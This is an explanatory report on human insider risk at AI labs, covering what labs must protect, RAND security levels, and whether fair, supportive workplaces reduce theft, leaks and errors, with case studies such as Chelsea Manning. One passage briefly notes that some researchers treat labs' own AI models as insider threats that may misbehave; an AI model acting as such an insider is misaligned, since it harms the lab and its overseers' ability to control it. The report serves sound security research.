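# Workplace Culture and Security in AI Labs: Is a Healthy Organisation a More Secure One?

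## What is insider risk, and what do AI labs have to lose?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or buildings will harm it, on purpose or by accident. The person is usually an employee or a contractor, and the harm can range from espionage to an email sent to the wrong address. Governments, banks and weapons makers have worried about insider risk for decades, and many have insider risk programmes, which are teams with their own procedures for preventing, detecting and responding to such harm.

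AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, were late to address insider risk. In May 2024, the American research organisation RAND (2024) included insider programmes in a short list of measures that labs should adopt to protect their models, and found that none of the measures was widely used. Since then, the labs' secrets have become more valuable, and rivals and foreign states want them.

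The obvious remedy is to give fewer people access, monitor them more and punish violations more harshly. Some researchers on insider risk argue that treating staff well also helps. They say people whose employer treats them fairly, supports them and doesn't exhaust them are less likely to steal, leak or make mistakes, and more likely to report a problem while it is still small. If they are right, a healthy organisation is also a more secure one.

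### Who counts as an insider

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They treat intent as a scale, with people who do harm unknowingly at one end, so the definition is wider than "betrays" suggests. This matters for any argument about working conditions, because a tired engineer who misconfigures a server can expose as much as a thief would take.

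Most insiders who cause harm don't intend to. The most common are careless, badly trained or overloaded. Next, in rough order of frequency, are people who knowingly bypass a rule because it gets in their way. For example, a researcher might copy code to a personal laptop to finish an experiment over the weekend, perhaps because her manager has set a deadline. Malicious insiders, who steal for money, take revenge for a grievance or leak out of conviction, are rarer. Insiders whom an outsider coerces through blackmail or threats are rarer still. There are also planted employees, who take the job in order to steal. People can move between these categories. If the researcher still has the code on her laptop when a competitor offers her a job, she can steal it without copying any more files.

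According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. Vetting (checks on a person's background and conduct) at the hiring stage can't catch a motive that does not exist yet, so the workplace could make a difference. But a person can also turn because of gambling debts, a divorce or an approach from a foreign intelligence service, none of which the employer caused. Known cases also include only insiders who were caught, so they are likely to leave out well-trained infiltrators.

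Martin and Mercer expect insiders to do the most damage when a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribes, extortion and planted job candidates among the ways to reach an AI company through its staff, and counts people among the most common routes of attack. It is not entirely clear how well the standard defences work against these threats. Martin and Mercer call personnel security an immature discipline and say that little empirical evidence supports many of its established practices.

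Some researchers now count AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a company's systems with some independence) as insiders too, but this report covers only people. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, urged labs to treat their own models as a new type of insider threat. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put misbehaving models and disloyal employees under separate headings.

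### What a lab has to protect

The best-known asset is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them has the model and avoids most of the expense of training it. Training a leading model takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. A thief can also run the copy without the safeguards that the developer puts around the commercial version.

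Staff can access much more than the model weights. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, the systems that test models for dangerous behaviour, security controls and the company's code. Some employees also work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters, and with models that the public will not see for weeks or months. Besides stealing, an insider could use an unreleased model to mount a cyberattack, or could corrupt the data or code used to train the next one. Delaney and colleagues warn that this kind of sabotage may be hard to detect and may compound over time. Labs also hold the secrets any technology company has, such as product plans and customers' data.

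By December 2026 the labs also held secrets that their models had helped to produce. US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The officials judged the danger neither immediate nor widespread, but such software is clearly a target for theft.

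Training methods may be the hardest thing to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one model that is ready to run, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these resources can sell the method to someone who has them.

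### Why a remembered secret is harder to guard than a file

The size of a weights file helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A lab can keep the file on a few servers, ban it from laptops, log everyone who accesses it and cap the speed at which data leaves the network. Under a cap of one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic in a similar way, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

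None of this protects an idea. Thiergart points out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They considered it compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Server logs don't record a chat at a party, and a researcher who resigns still remembers what she learned after the company cancels her password and takes back her laptop.

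Some methods are too long to memorise. A training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so a thief would need to take a file. Competitors can work out other methods from how a released model behaves, without an insider's help, and some methods lose their value in weeks. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how much an insight is worth and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't assume that its most valuable secrets are the ones too long to memorise.

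Twenty specialists in AI and security gave their views, either at a workshop in May 2025 or separately. Their top concern was human intelligence, which means getting secrets out of people. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including former employees and exposed passwords. These are opinions about what an attacker could do, and they don't show how often anyone does it.

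The main structural defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentation, which means limiting each person's access to the information their own work requires. An insider can then give away only part of the whole. But stricter compartments make it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from several teams, which they often need to do. Compartmentation also can't keep a secret from the people who need it for their work. What they do with it outside the office depends largely on their care and goodwill, which is a reason to pay attention to workplace culture.

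### How secure are the labs now?

Security is usually measured on a scale of five levels that RAND published in 2024. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. A level 1 system stops an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. Level 2 stops a competent professional with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 covers organised crime groups of about ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, as well as insiders, who have far less money but start with access. Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state agencies, which involve roughly a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million. Level 5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which involve a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. An employee working for a foreign government does not fit neatly at level 3, because they also have the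 government's resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assign planted operatives to levels 4 and 5, and say they are difficult to detect even at those levels.

According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the companies' security assessments, and Reuters could not confirm the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic conceded in August, according to Free Press Journal, that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or the more advanced state-backed hackers, and added that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

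In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of the labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at broadly level 3. That would be slow progress, but these are informal estimates by different people, so a difference of half a level means little. Better figures may never become public. Delaney and colleagues want labs to report their security violations and insider risk statistics to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use a published account of the defences to get around them.

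RAND places insiders at level 3, so a lab that falls short of that level is weak against its own staff as well as against criminals. Labs appear able to close this gap. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for protecting weights at that level, designed to be put in place within six to 12 months. Level 5 is much further off, but a task force is developing a standard for it that covers insiders, computers, buildings and suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

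### Security and safety

In AI companies, security means protecting secrets and keeping intruders out, while safety means keeping the AI from doing harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon or deceiving its users. A lab can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request might sit on a server that half the company can copy from.

Safety and security affect each other. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals, so a security failure can undo years of safety work. The two can also conflict. An employee who tells a journalist that a model failed its safety tests has leaked confidential information, but may also have done the public a service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting channels and whistleblower protection among their level 2 security measures, so even people who work to prevent leaks see a reason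 to give worried staff a way to raise concerns.

### Culture, health and wellbeing

"Healthy organisation" can mean several things. Organisational culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits from which staff learn what their colleagues expect and tolerate. A new engineer who sees a manager thank a colleague for skipping a code review to meet a launch date learns that this is acceptable. Security culture is the part of organisational culture that concerns protecting information, people and equipment. In an office with a strong security culture, staff stop strangers who have no badge, and nobody thinks it rude.

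Organisational health is the degree to which working conditions, formal and informal, support both the work and the wellbeing of the people doing it. If two members of a team of six resign, a healthy organisation hires replacements or cuts the team's workload instead of leaving the remaining four to absorb it. Individual wellbeing is how one person is doing, and it can be poor even in a healthy organisation. For example, an engineer whose marriage is ending may sleep four hours a night however well her employer treats her.

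These things often go together, but they don't have to. A lab where everybody discusses everything over lunch may have happy staff and a dreadful security culture, and staff at a weapons laboratory may follow the badge rules perfectly even though the night shift is exhausted. Studies also differ in which of these they measure. A questionnaire about burnout measures wellbeing, while a count of how many employees report a suspicious email is closer to a measure of security culture. A strong result on either would not show whether better management makes an organisation harder to steal from.

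## Why would a healthy organisation be more secure?

Nguyen, Allen and Parsons (2023), in *Advancing an Organizational Health Perspective for Insider Threat Prevention and Management*, argue that organisational health may be key to preventing insider threats. Most research on malicious insiders focuses on what goes wrong, such as a difficult personality, a grievance or stress at work. Nguyen and colleagues ask what keeps everyone else loyal, and answer that people tend to protect an organisation where they feel they belong and can do good work. An employer can encourage this through its hiring and the support it gives staff.

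Fit matters in hiring. A recruit who shares the organisation's values is more likely to adopt its aims as her own. If her skills suit the job, she is less likely to end up overwhelmed or bored, either of which can make her resentful. If she gets on with the team, her colleagues are less likely to exclude her. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want job advertisements to be accurate. A lab that promises a young researcher original work and then has her clean data for a year gives her a reason to be disgruntled.

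Hiring for fit has limits as a security measure. Candidates can fake fit in an interview, and a planted employee has good reason to rehearse. Hiring for fit can also fill a team with people who think alike and are slow to suspect one another.

Support includes fair pay and promotion, manageable workloads, varied tasks and some say over how to do them. Nguyen and colleagues say leaders have an outsized influence, because staff copy what leaders do and notice what they reward. If the head of research shares her password to save time, her team will learn more from that than from the security training.

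Most of the evidence behind these claims concerns lesser offences than espionage. Psychologists have long studied counterproductive work behaviour, their term for deliberate acts that harm an employer or colleagues, from slacking to sabotage. Nguyen and colleagues cite reviews which found that staff who feel supported do less of it. They also cite research on political violence, in which social exclusion is associated with radical intentions, to suggest that support prevents graver acts too. This is quite a leap, because someone who takes long lunches in response to a manager's favouritism may never consider selling a secret. The argument also covers only intentional harm, so it leaves out the careless and exhausted insiders who cause most incidents.

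### Why people follow rules when nobody is watching

Nguyen and colleagues offer their proposal as a framework for positive deterrence, which means reducing insider risk through management practices that make staff want to protect the organisation. Moore (2021), in *Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations*, contrasts this with command-and-control measures (rules, access limits, monitoring and punishment). Moore works at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. He thinks organisations need both approaches, and that most have neglected positive deterrence.

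His theory draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who distinguished three reasons why people do what an organisation wants. For example, a company might forbid its engineers to copy code to personal laptops. One engineer obeys because the company logs every copy and would dismiss him. Kelman called this compliance, and it lasts only while someone is watching. Another obeys because she likes her team and wants to remain part of it. This is identification, and it lasts as long as she values the relationship. A third obeys because he believes the code would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He has internalised the aim behind the rule, and will follow the rule as long as he finds that aim credible.

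Tom Tyler, also a psychologist, applied these ideas to rule-following at work, where an employer can control staff from outside or encourage them to regulate themselves. Moore classes compliance as command-and-control, and both identification and internalisation as positive deterrence. By this standard, a bonus for passing a security quiz is not positive deterrence, because it works only while the company keeps paying it.

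Compliance does little for the secrets that staff carry in their heads, which no log can track. Those depend on identification and internalisation.

Moore also uses research that distinguishes people who mainly try to avoid losses from people who mainly pursue gains. Rules and monitoring suit the first group but hinder the second. AI labs recruit people to build things nobody has built before, so they probably employ many who find rules stifling.

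Moore recommends practices such as helpful supervision, open communication, fair procedures and rewards for good work. These are meant to raise perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. He argues that this support makes staff more committed to the organisation and more trusting of it, and a small survey by his institute linked it with less misbehaviour. Security measures can have the opposite effect if staff feel that their employer sees them all as suspects.

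### Broken psychological contracts

Loyalty can also collapse. Psychological contract theory, which Moore credits to the organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau, offers an explanation. A psychological contract is the unwritten exchange an employee believes they have with their employer. The employee offers effort, loyalty and respect for the rules, and expects decent pay, meaningful work, fair treatment and some control over their day in return.

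Suppose a new manager starts to humiliate an employee in meetings. Her written contract has not changed, but she thinks the company has broken its side of the bargain, so she gives less in return. She might work less, ignore rules she used to follow, or resign. In rare cases, people in her position go on to steal or commit sabotage.

Because the contract exists in the employee's mind, an employer can break it without knowing. This is a particular risk for AI labs, where some staff joined because of what the company said about safety or the public good. A researcher who took a job on that basis may feel cheated when the company changes course, even if her salary has doubled.

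The theory explains why people withdraw their loyalty much better than it explains why they steal. Thousands of employees feel let down every year, and nearly all of them complain or leave. Some other factor, such as money trouble, an outside offer or an unusual temperament, must separate out the few who do serious harm.

The whole argument combines several claims that could be true or false independently. Four causal links do most of the work.

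### Fair treatment leaves fewer grievances

Suppose a lab passes over an engineer for promotion. He will be disappointed, but whether he feels wronged depends on how the lab made the decision. If it published the criteria, applied them to everyone and explained the result to him in person, he may put it down to his own record or bad luck. If the job went to the manager's friend, he will blame the lab. A grievance gives him a motive for revenge and an excuse for things he would otherwise think wrong, such as taking code to his next employer because the lab "owes" him.

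Figures in the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) suggest that grievances play a small part. It covers about 1,100 insiders in US cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property. Only 51 of them, or 4.6%, showed signs of disgruntlement, and 34 of the 51 had sabotaged computer systems. On these figures, fair treatment might prevent some sabotage and very little else. But the true share of disgruntled insiders is probably higher, because the information is public and comes mainly from federal criminal cases, where a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant took and has less need to establish whether he had a grievance.

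Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) came closer to supporting the link in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*. They found that stressful events, including sanctions by the employer, had contributed to most of the sabotage and espionage cases they examined. However, these events don't necessarily reflect an unhealthy workplace, since a stressful event can be a divorce and a sanction can be fair.

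A proper test would compare insiders who did harm with colleagues who had the same job and access but did none. If the two groups had been equally aggrieved, the link between grievance and harm would not hold. Band and colleagues called for better information on how common such risk factors are among staff in general, because studying offenders alone can't provide it.

### Rested staff make fewer mistakes

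Exhausted employees can cause damage without meaning to. An engineer who has worked since eight in the morning moves a dataset at midnight and forgets to restrict access to the new folder. She might notice the mistake if she were less tired, or a colleague might catch it if her team were larger. An understaffed security team also takes longer to install updates and read alerts.

This is the simplest of the four links, and it applies to devoted employees as much as to resentful ones. Devoted employees may be more at risk, because they tend to work later into the night.

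If the error rate per task stayed the same however long people worked, that would be evidence against the idea that overwork causes security mistakes. The rate has to be per task because busy people handle more systems and so have more chances to get something wrong. Some mistakes also come from bad training or confusing software, which rest won't fix.

### Trusting staff report concerns earlier

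For a warning to help, someone has to notice a problem, such as a teammate downloading files unrelated to his project. That person has to realise that it might matter, decide to report it and know whom to tell. The organisation then has to respond sensibly. People often notice a problem and do nothing because they don't want to inform on a friend or get him fired, they fear retaliation, or they assume that someone else has already reported it.

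Trust mainly affects whether staff report concerns about a colleague. They will be readier to do so if the last report led to a quiet conversation and help with a drinking problem, and will say nothing if it ended with a security guard walking a colleague to the door over a misunderstanding.

People are also more likely to report their own mistakes if they have psychological safety, the belief that they can admit a mistake or raise a concern at work without being punished for it. For example, an engineer who types his password into a fake login page might tell the security team within five minutes, while they can still lock the account.

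The time between noticing a problem and reporting it is a better test of the link than the number of reports, which could rise because staff have become more open or because more is going wrong. A lab could send its staff harmless simulated attacks and record how long each team took to report them. If teams that trusted management were no quicker than teams that didn't, this would be strong evidence against the link.

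### Respected staff accept controls

Every security control takes up somebody's time, and staff often decide for themselves whether to follow it. *Employees behaving badly*, an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, calls staff who knowingly bypass rules "everyday insider threats". These staff think that bypassing the rules serves their employer, and many of them don't expect to get caught.

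Monitoring staff can make security worse. In *Tackling the Insider Threat*, Catrantzos (2010) questioned 12 experienced investigators, managers and security specialists in three rounds. Those who had run critical infrastructure told him that staff who felt spied on found inventive ways to evade the surveillance. They said evasion became a game and a source of pride, and that experienced staff taught newcomers how to do it.

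Treating researchers with respect might break this pattern. A security team could ask them which controls take the most time, drop the ones that achieve little, explain the rest and apply them to executives too. Researchers would then have reason to see the remaining rules as legitimate, and might follow them even when it was inconvenient and nobody was checking.

People may also bypass a control because it wastes an hour a day, in which case they need a faster tool, and respect has little to do with it. Catrantzos cites the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that users often have sound reasons for rejecting security advice. One could test this explanation by comparing well-treated and badly treated teams that lose the same amount of time to the same control. If both bypassed it equally often, convenience would be the better explanation.

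### Bribed, blackmailed and planted insiders

Even if all four links hold, they don't apply equally to every kind of insider. The table shows the expected effect for each.

| Kind of insider | Fairness: fewer grievances | Rest: fewer mistakes | Trust: earlier reports | Respect: controls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or overloaded | Little effect | Strong effect | Strong: admits mistakes sooner | Some: takes more care over procedures |
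| Knowingly bypasses rules | Little effect | Some: less pressure to cut corners | Some: colleagues speak up | Strong effect |
| Aggrieved | Strong effect | Little effect | Some: colleagues notice the anger | Little effect |
| Bribed | Some: less resentment to exploit | None | Some, if colleagues notice | Indirect: colleagues leave fewer gaps |
| Ideologically committed | Uncertain | None | Some, if the person raises the concern first | Indirect |
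| Blackmailed | None | None | Some, if the victim asks for help | Indirect |
| Planted | None | None | Some, if colleagues notice | Indirect |

The main objection is based on the lower rows. A good workplace does little to stop people who take bribes, give in to blackmail, act for a cause or join in order to steal, and these include the people a foreign state would use.

Fair pay and flexible hours would not stop an employee from helping thieves to save his family. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Robbers dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, kidnapped their families and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

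The 12 experts whom Catrantzos consulted first named the disgruntled employee as the worst threat, but they changed their minds when Catrantzos asked them to think like attackers. They reasoned that a resentful employee is volatile and takes direction badly, while an infiltrator follows orders and avoids attracting attention. They were imagining terrorists trying to destroy an institution, and a newcomer could learn enough to help with that in a fairly junior job. Stealing an AI lab's best methods may require more seniority, so a resentful, long-serving researcher could still be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a newly hired infiltrator.

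The usual argument is that a healthy workplace addresses the causes of most insider incidents, because most of the insiders responsible are not spies. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, notes in *Our Approach* that insider cases often have no foreign connection. The Software Engineering Institute found that outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of the malicious insiders in its collection of cases. Careless insiders are more common than malicious ones.

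But the most common incidents may not cause most of the harm. As an invented example, suppose careless staff at a lab cause 100 incidents a year at $50,000 each, and a spy has a one in 50 chance each year of stealing a model worth $5 billion. The expected cost is $5 million a year for carelessness and $100 million for espionage. Halving the number of careless incidents would save $2.5 million a year, while reducing the chance of theft by a tenth would save $10 million. The usual reply may be good enough for a hospital or a shop, but it isn't for a company with a few extremely valuable secrets.

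A stronger reply is that the kinds of insider overlap and affect one another. Recruiters look for people with a weakness they can use, such as resentment. Band and colleagues found stressful events behind espionage as well as sabotage. Blackmail over a gambling debt works only while the victim is afraid to tell his employer, so he is harder to blackmail if he expects help rather than dismissal. An infiltrator benefits when friendly colleagues teach him how to dodge the monitoring.

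To counter infiltrators, Catrantzos wants organisations to rely less on specialists who watch from a distance and more on the team around each employee. He compares a co-worker to a co-pilot, who has to be ready to fly the plane if the pilot falters. This can only work if the team cares about the organisation, so his remedy is closer to the organisational health argument than his diagnosis suggests.

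### Loyal people who break the rules

Ideologically committed insiders pose a different problem, because some of them care deeply about the organisation they harm. Moore uses psychologist Dominic Packer's model of what people do when a group's conduct conflicts with their own standards. People who feel little attachment to the group tend to disengage, while those who feel strongly attached may go along uneasily or dissent.

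Two researchers might react differently when their lab quietly drops a safety commitment. One sees the work as just a job, so he isn't much bothered and starts looking for another. The other joined because of the commitment and has spent four years defending the company to her friends. She complains to her manager, then to her manager's manager, and when nothing happens she may send internal documents to a journalist.

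Positive deterrence is supposed to strengthen attachment, so in this situation it could increase the risk of a leak. Moore accepts this. He argues that people who care most about the organisation's welfare are more likely to dissent, while people who mainly want to keep their place in it are more likely to conform. His chart of how the risk rises is hypothetical, and he calls for studies to test it. He thinks good grievance procedures and whistleblower programmes can make dissent productive, and he doesn't treat it as inherently bad.

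Attention from managers might also help. Moore quotes the chair of an Australian information security association, who claimed that if someone had taken a continuing interest in Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked US surveillance secrets in 2013, they would have seen warning signs. Perhaps so, but a manager who noticed that Snowden objected to mass surveillance might not have been able to change his mind.

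### When trust hides a problem

Close, trusting teams might also be worse at noticing insider threats. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a well-liked employee is also trustworthy. They think the danger is greatest in organisations that regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite, because constant talk of loyalty can persuade managers that insider threats happen only elsewhere. AI labs could easily come to think this way, since they compete fiercely for a small number of famous researchers.

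One of their examples is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 government forces attacked Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials then suggested moving Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused, saying that she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Two of the guards, one of them her personal favourite, killed her that October. She had kept them for political reasons, not simply out of misplaced affection. But the officer in charge of her security admitted that his team had prepared for an attack from outside and had not foreseen one from within the house.

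Misplaced trust can also reinforce itself. A manager who trusts an employee checks his work less often and so finds fewer problems. This seems to justify the trust, so the manager checks even less and perhaps gives the employee wider access. Researchers call this the trust trap. Colleagues can fall into it too. One of Catrantzos's experts observed that co-workers are more likely to defend than report a traitor who has come across as "just one of the guys".

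The effect of trust on security depends on whom people trust. Trust in management should make staff readier to report a problem, while trust in a particular colleague makes them less likely to notice one. In a lab with both kinds of trust, staff might report every suspicious email within minutes but fail to notice that a popular engineer is copying files. If so, close teams would report their own mistakes faster than other teams do, but each other's odd behaviour more slowly. Researchers would have to count the two kinds of report separately to see this difference.

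### The argument applied to AI labs

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* (Malhotra, October 2023) applies much of this thinking to AI companies, chip makers and AI regulators. Malhotra wants employers to look after staff before anything goes wrong, partly because most incidents are errors. Colleagues should check in with each other about money, relationships and mental health, and benefits should suit the workforce, such as childcare for young parents. Reports that a colleague is behaving oddly should usually lead to help for that colleague, and only rarely to catching a thief.

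Malhotra also recommends flatter hierarchies, less outsourcing and remote work, a dedicated insider risk programme, and whistleblowing rules that make it clear to junior staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow. He thinks even a manager's passing remark can matter. After a wave of cyberattacks, for example, a manager who tells staff to leave security to the experts teaches them that it is none of their business, and one who says how hard it is to know whom to trust teaches them to suspect each other. Thanking the security team for keeping everyone's tools running would instead make security part of the common effort.

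Some of Malhotra's advice conflicts. In his summary, he tells employers to screen recruits for traits such as deceitfulness and emotional coldness, but he later calls this impractical because candidates can hide them. He warns that extreme monitoring damages trust, yet he suggests feeding personnel records into monitoring systems and describes a system that could temporarily cut off an employee's access to sensitive files if a "trustworthiness score" fell. An engineer who knew about such a system would be unwise to tell a colleague that he was in debt. Employees would then be less honest in check-ins, and the lab would lose the early warning that the check-ins were supposed to provide.

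Malhotra relied on general research about insiders, including a literature review by RAND, and had not yet interviewed security staff at AI labs. A reader commented on the post that large AI labs face a particular problem because some employees will always disagree with company policy, especially on whether to release models openly, and this raises the underlying risk. Childcare won't settle such a disagreement, but clear whistleblowing rules might give employees a way to raise it without going to the press.

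## What do known insider cases reveal about the workplace?

After a serious betrayal, investigators usually write a long report on the person responsible and the missed warnings. Researchers have studied hundreds of these cases to learn what the insiders had in common and how their employers had treated them.

### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) divides the path to a hostile act into four stages. A person brings certain predispositions to the job, comes under stress, starts to behave in ways that worry other people, and then meets a response from the employer that makes matters worse. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, usually in that order. Shaw and Sellers say that very few employees go through all four stages, and that a good intervention can take even those people off the path. NPSA, the British government's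 authority on physical and personnel security, teaches the same sequence in its course *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*.

Predispositions include psychiatric disorders and addictions that affect judgement, difficulty getting on with others, a record of breaking rules, and ties to people who might want the organisation's secrets. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, had enlisted after a judge offered him a choice between the military and jail for burglary. Shaw and Sellers write that normal, well-adjusted people don't commit hostile insider acts, but also that only a small minority of people with such traits ever cause harm, and only after further stress. Employers may therefore still be able to reduce the risk after hiring.

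Some of this stress has nothing to do with work. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. But work often plays a part. In another 2010 study, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review or a falling-out, before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they handed over any information.

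These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They come from an unpublished manuscript, and the rise from the first to the second doesn't show that pressure was increasing. A spy normally makes contact before handing anything over, so every bad experience that counts towards the first figure also counts towards the second. Most people who stay in a job for several years have an argument or a disappointing review at some point.

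In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw has since added stressors that affect a whole organisation, such as a change of leadership, a merger or redundancies. He also added conflict between an employee's values and the employer's conduct. Security practitioners suggested many of these changes from experience, and Shaw calls them useful hypotheses.

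At the third stage, other people can see that something is wrong. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told lies about kidnapping and torture. In 49 cases of computer sabotage that the U.S. Secret Service studied with the Software Engineering Institute, 80% of the insiders behaved unusually at work beforehand.

The employer can then go wrong by doing nothing. Managers may never hear about the behaviour, because privacy rules and departmental boundaries prevent information from being shared, or because co-workers keep quiet. An employer can also overreact. One company fired its chief information officer for using his position to monitor executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. He blamed the security staff, who he said had humiliated him by treating him abruptly and angrily. He had an obvious reason to blame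 someone else, but the company would have lost nothing by speaking to him civilly.

Dismissal is generally a dangerous moment. PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) reports that most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service study were former employees with a grudge. Dawn Cappelli of the Software Engineering Institute said that some employers did not cancel a dismissed person's access at all, while others missed a single gap that the person then found. Shaw and Sellers say that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage. This seems too high, because the Secret Service reported, apparently for the same cases, that 43% of the insiders had authorised access when they attacked.

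Insiders also sometimes reveal their plans before they act. In a study of attacks on financial firms, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and in 64% of those cases a co-worker was among the people who knew. So in about one attack in five, a colleague knew something and the attack still happened. This is some of the best support in the case literature for making it easier to report concerns. It doesn't show how often a colleague's warning works, because prevented attacks are unlikely to appear in a collection of attacks.

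### Chelsea Manning's path

Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who gave a very large number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010.

In their account, her predispositions were long-standing psychological problems, a history of being bullied, an incident in which she pulled a knife on her stepmother, and years of contact with hackers. They also list gender identity disorder, a diagnosis that American psychiatrists had replaced two years before the article appeared. The stressors began with her parents' divorce, a parent's alcoholism and a forced move, and continued with failure at school, lost jobs and trouble in the Army.

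Many people noticed that something was wrong in Chelsea Manning's case. She was recommended for discharge as early as basic training. The Army later reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video from inside a secure facility, and she reacted violently when a superior counselled her about her performance. The Army referred her for psychiatric treatment, and eventually demoted her and planned to discharge her.

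In the fourth stage, the Army mostly failed to act. It ignored a supervisor who wanted to discharge her and a psychological assessment that advised against sending her to Iraq. After a violent episode and the demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

The case fits the model well, but it is less clear what a healthier organisation would have changed. A unit that listened to its own supervisors and psychologists would probably have kept Manning away from Iraq, which supports the argument that healthier organisations are more secure. Cutting off her access when she was demoted in May 2010 would have been too late, because she had already sent WikiLeaks most of the documents. Manning also told her court martial that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. As with Snowden, kinder management might not have changed her mind.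 The 2015 model doesn't obviously account for someone who thinks the organisation is doing wrong, though Shaw's later addition of conflicts over values comes closer to doing so.

Weak security controls may also explain leaks of this kind. The Defense Science Board's *Strengthening Counterintelligence Capabilities Against the “Insider” Threat* (2020) blamed many costly losses on insiders who got round the security of classified networks with relative ease. The board, which advises the US defence secretary, complained that well-established controls were still missing or broken despite the lessons of high-profile cases. On this view, Manning's state of mind mattered less than one junior analyst's ability to copy so much without setting off an alarm. Both explanations can be true, but a lab with a limited budget would need to know which problem to fix first.

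### Spies who changed after they were hired

The American case for paying attention to existing staff comes largely from PERSEREC, a centre that studies personnel security for the US Department of Defense. It has followed more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War. All but one appear to have taken their government jobs with no intention of spying. The exception is Ana Montes, a defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. Shaw and Sellers think Cuban intelligence may have recruited her when she was a student in Madrid.

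The others apparently deserved to pass their initial vetting, and later ran into money trouble, developed a severe grievance or came to feel loyal to another country. An employer therefore had time to notice and help. But researchers have to use evidence that surfaced years later to infer what a person intended when he started the job. By then, the spy often had good reason to present himself as a loyal employee who had gone astray.

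The government rechecked people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mainly on them to report problems in between. Some convicted spies said they saw this as a five-year opportunity. In some cases they spied more intensively and planned to leave before the next check. More frequent vetting would address this. A manager who talks to her staff every week might also notice a change, unless the spy hides it well.

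PERSEREC has also studied how people take secrets out of the building, including people who only hoarded classified papers at home. It found that 73% used no technical means. Most often they carried the material out in a bag or briefcase, in a pocket or under a hat. Eleven people memorised the information instead.

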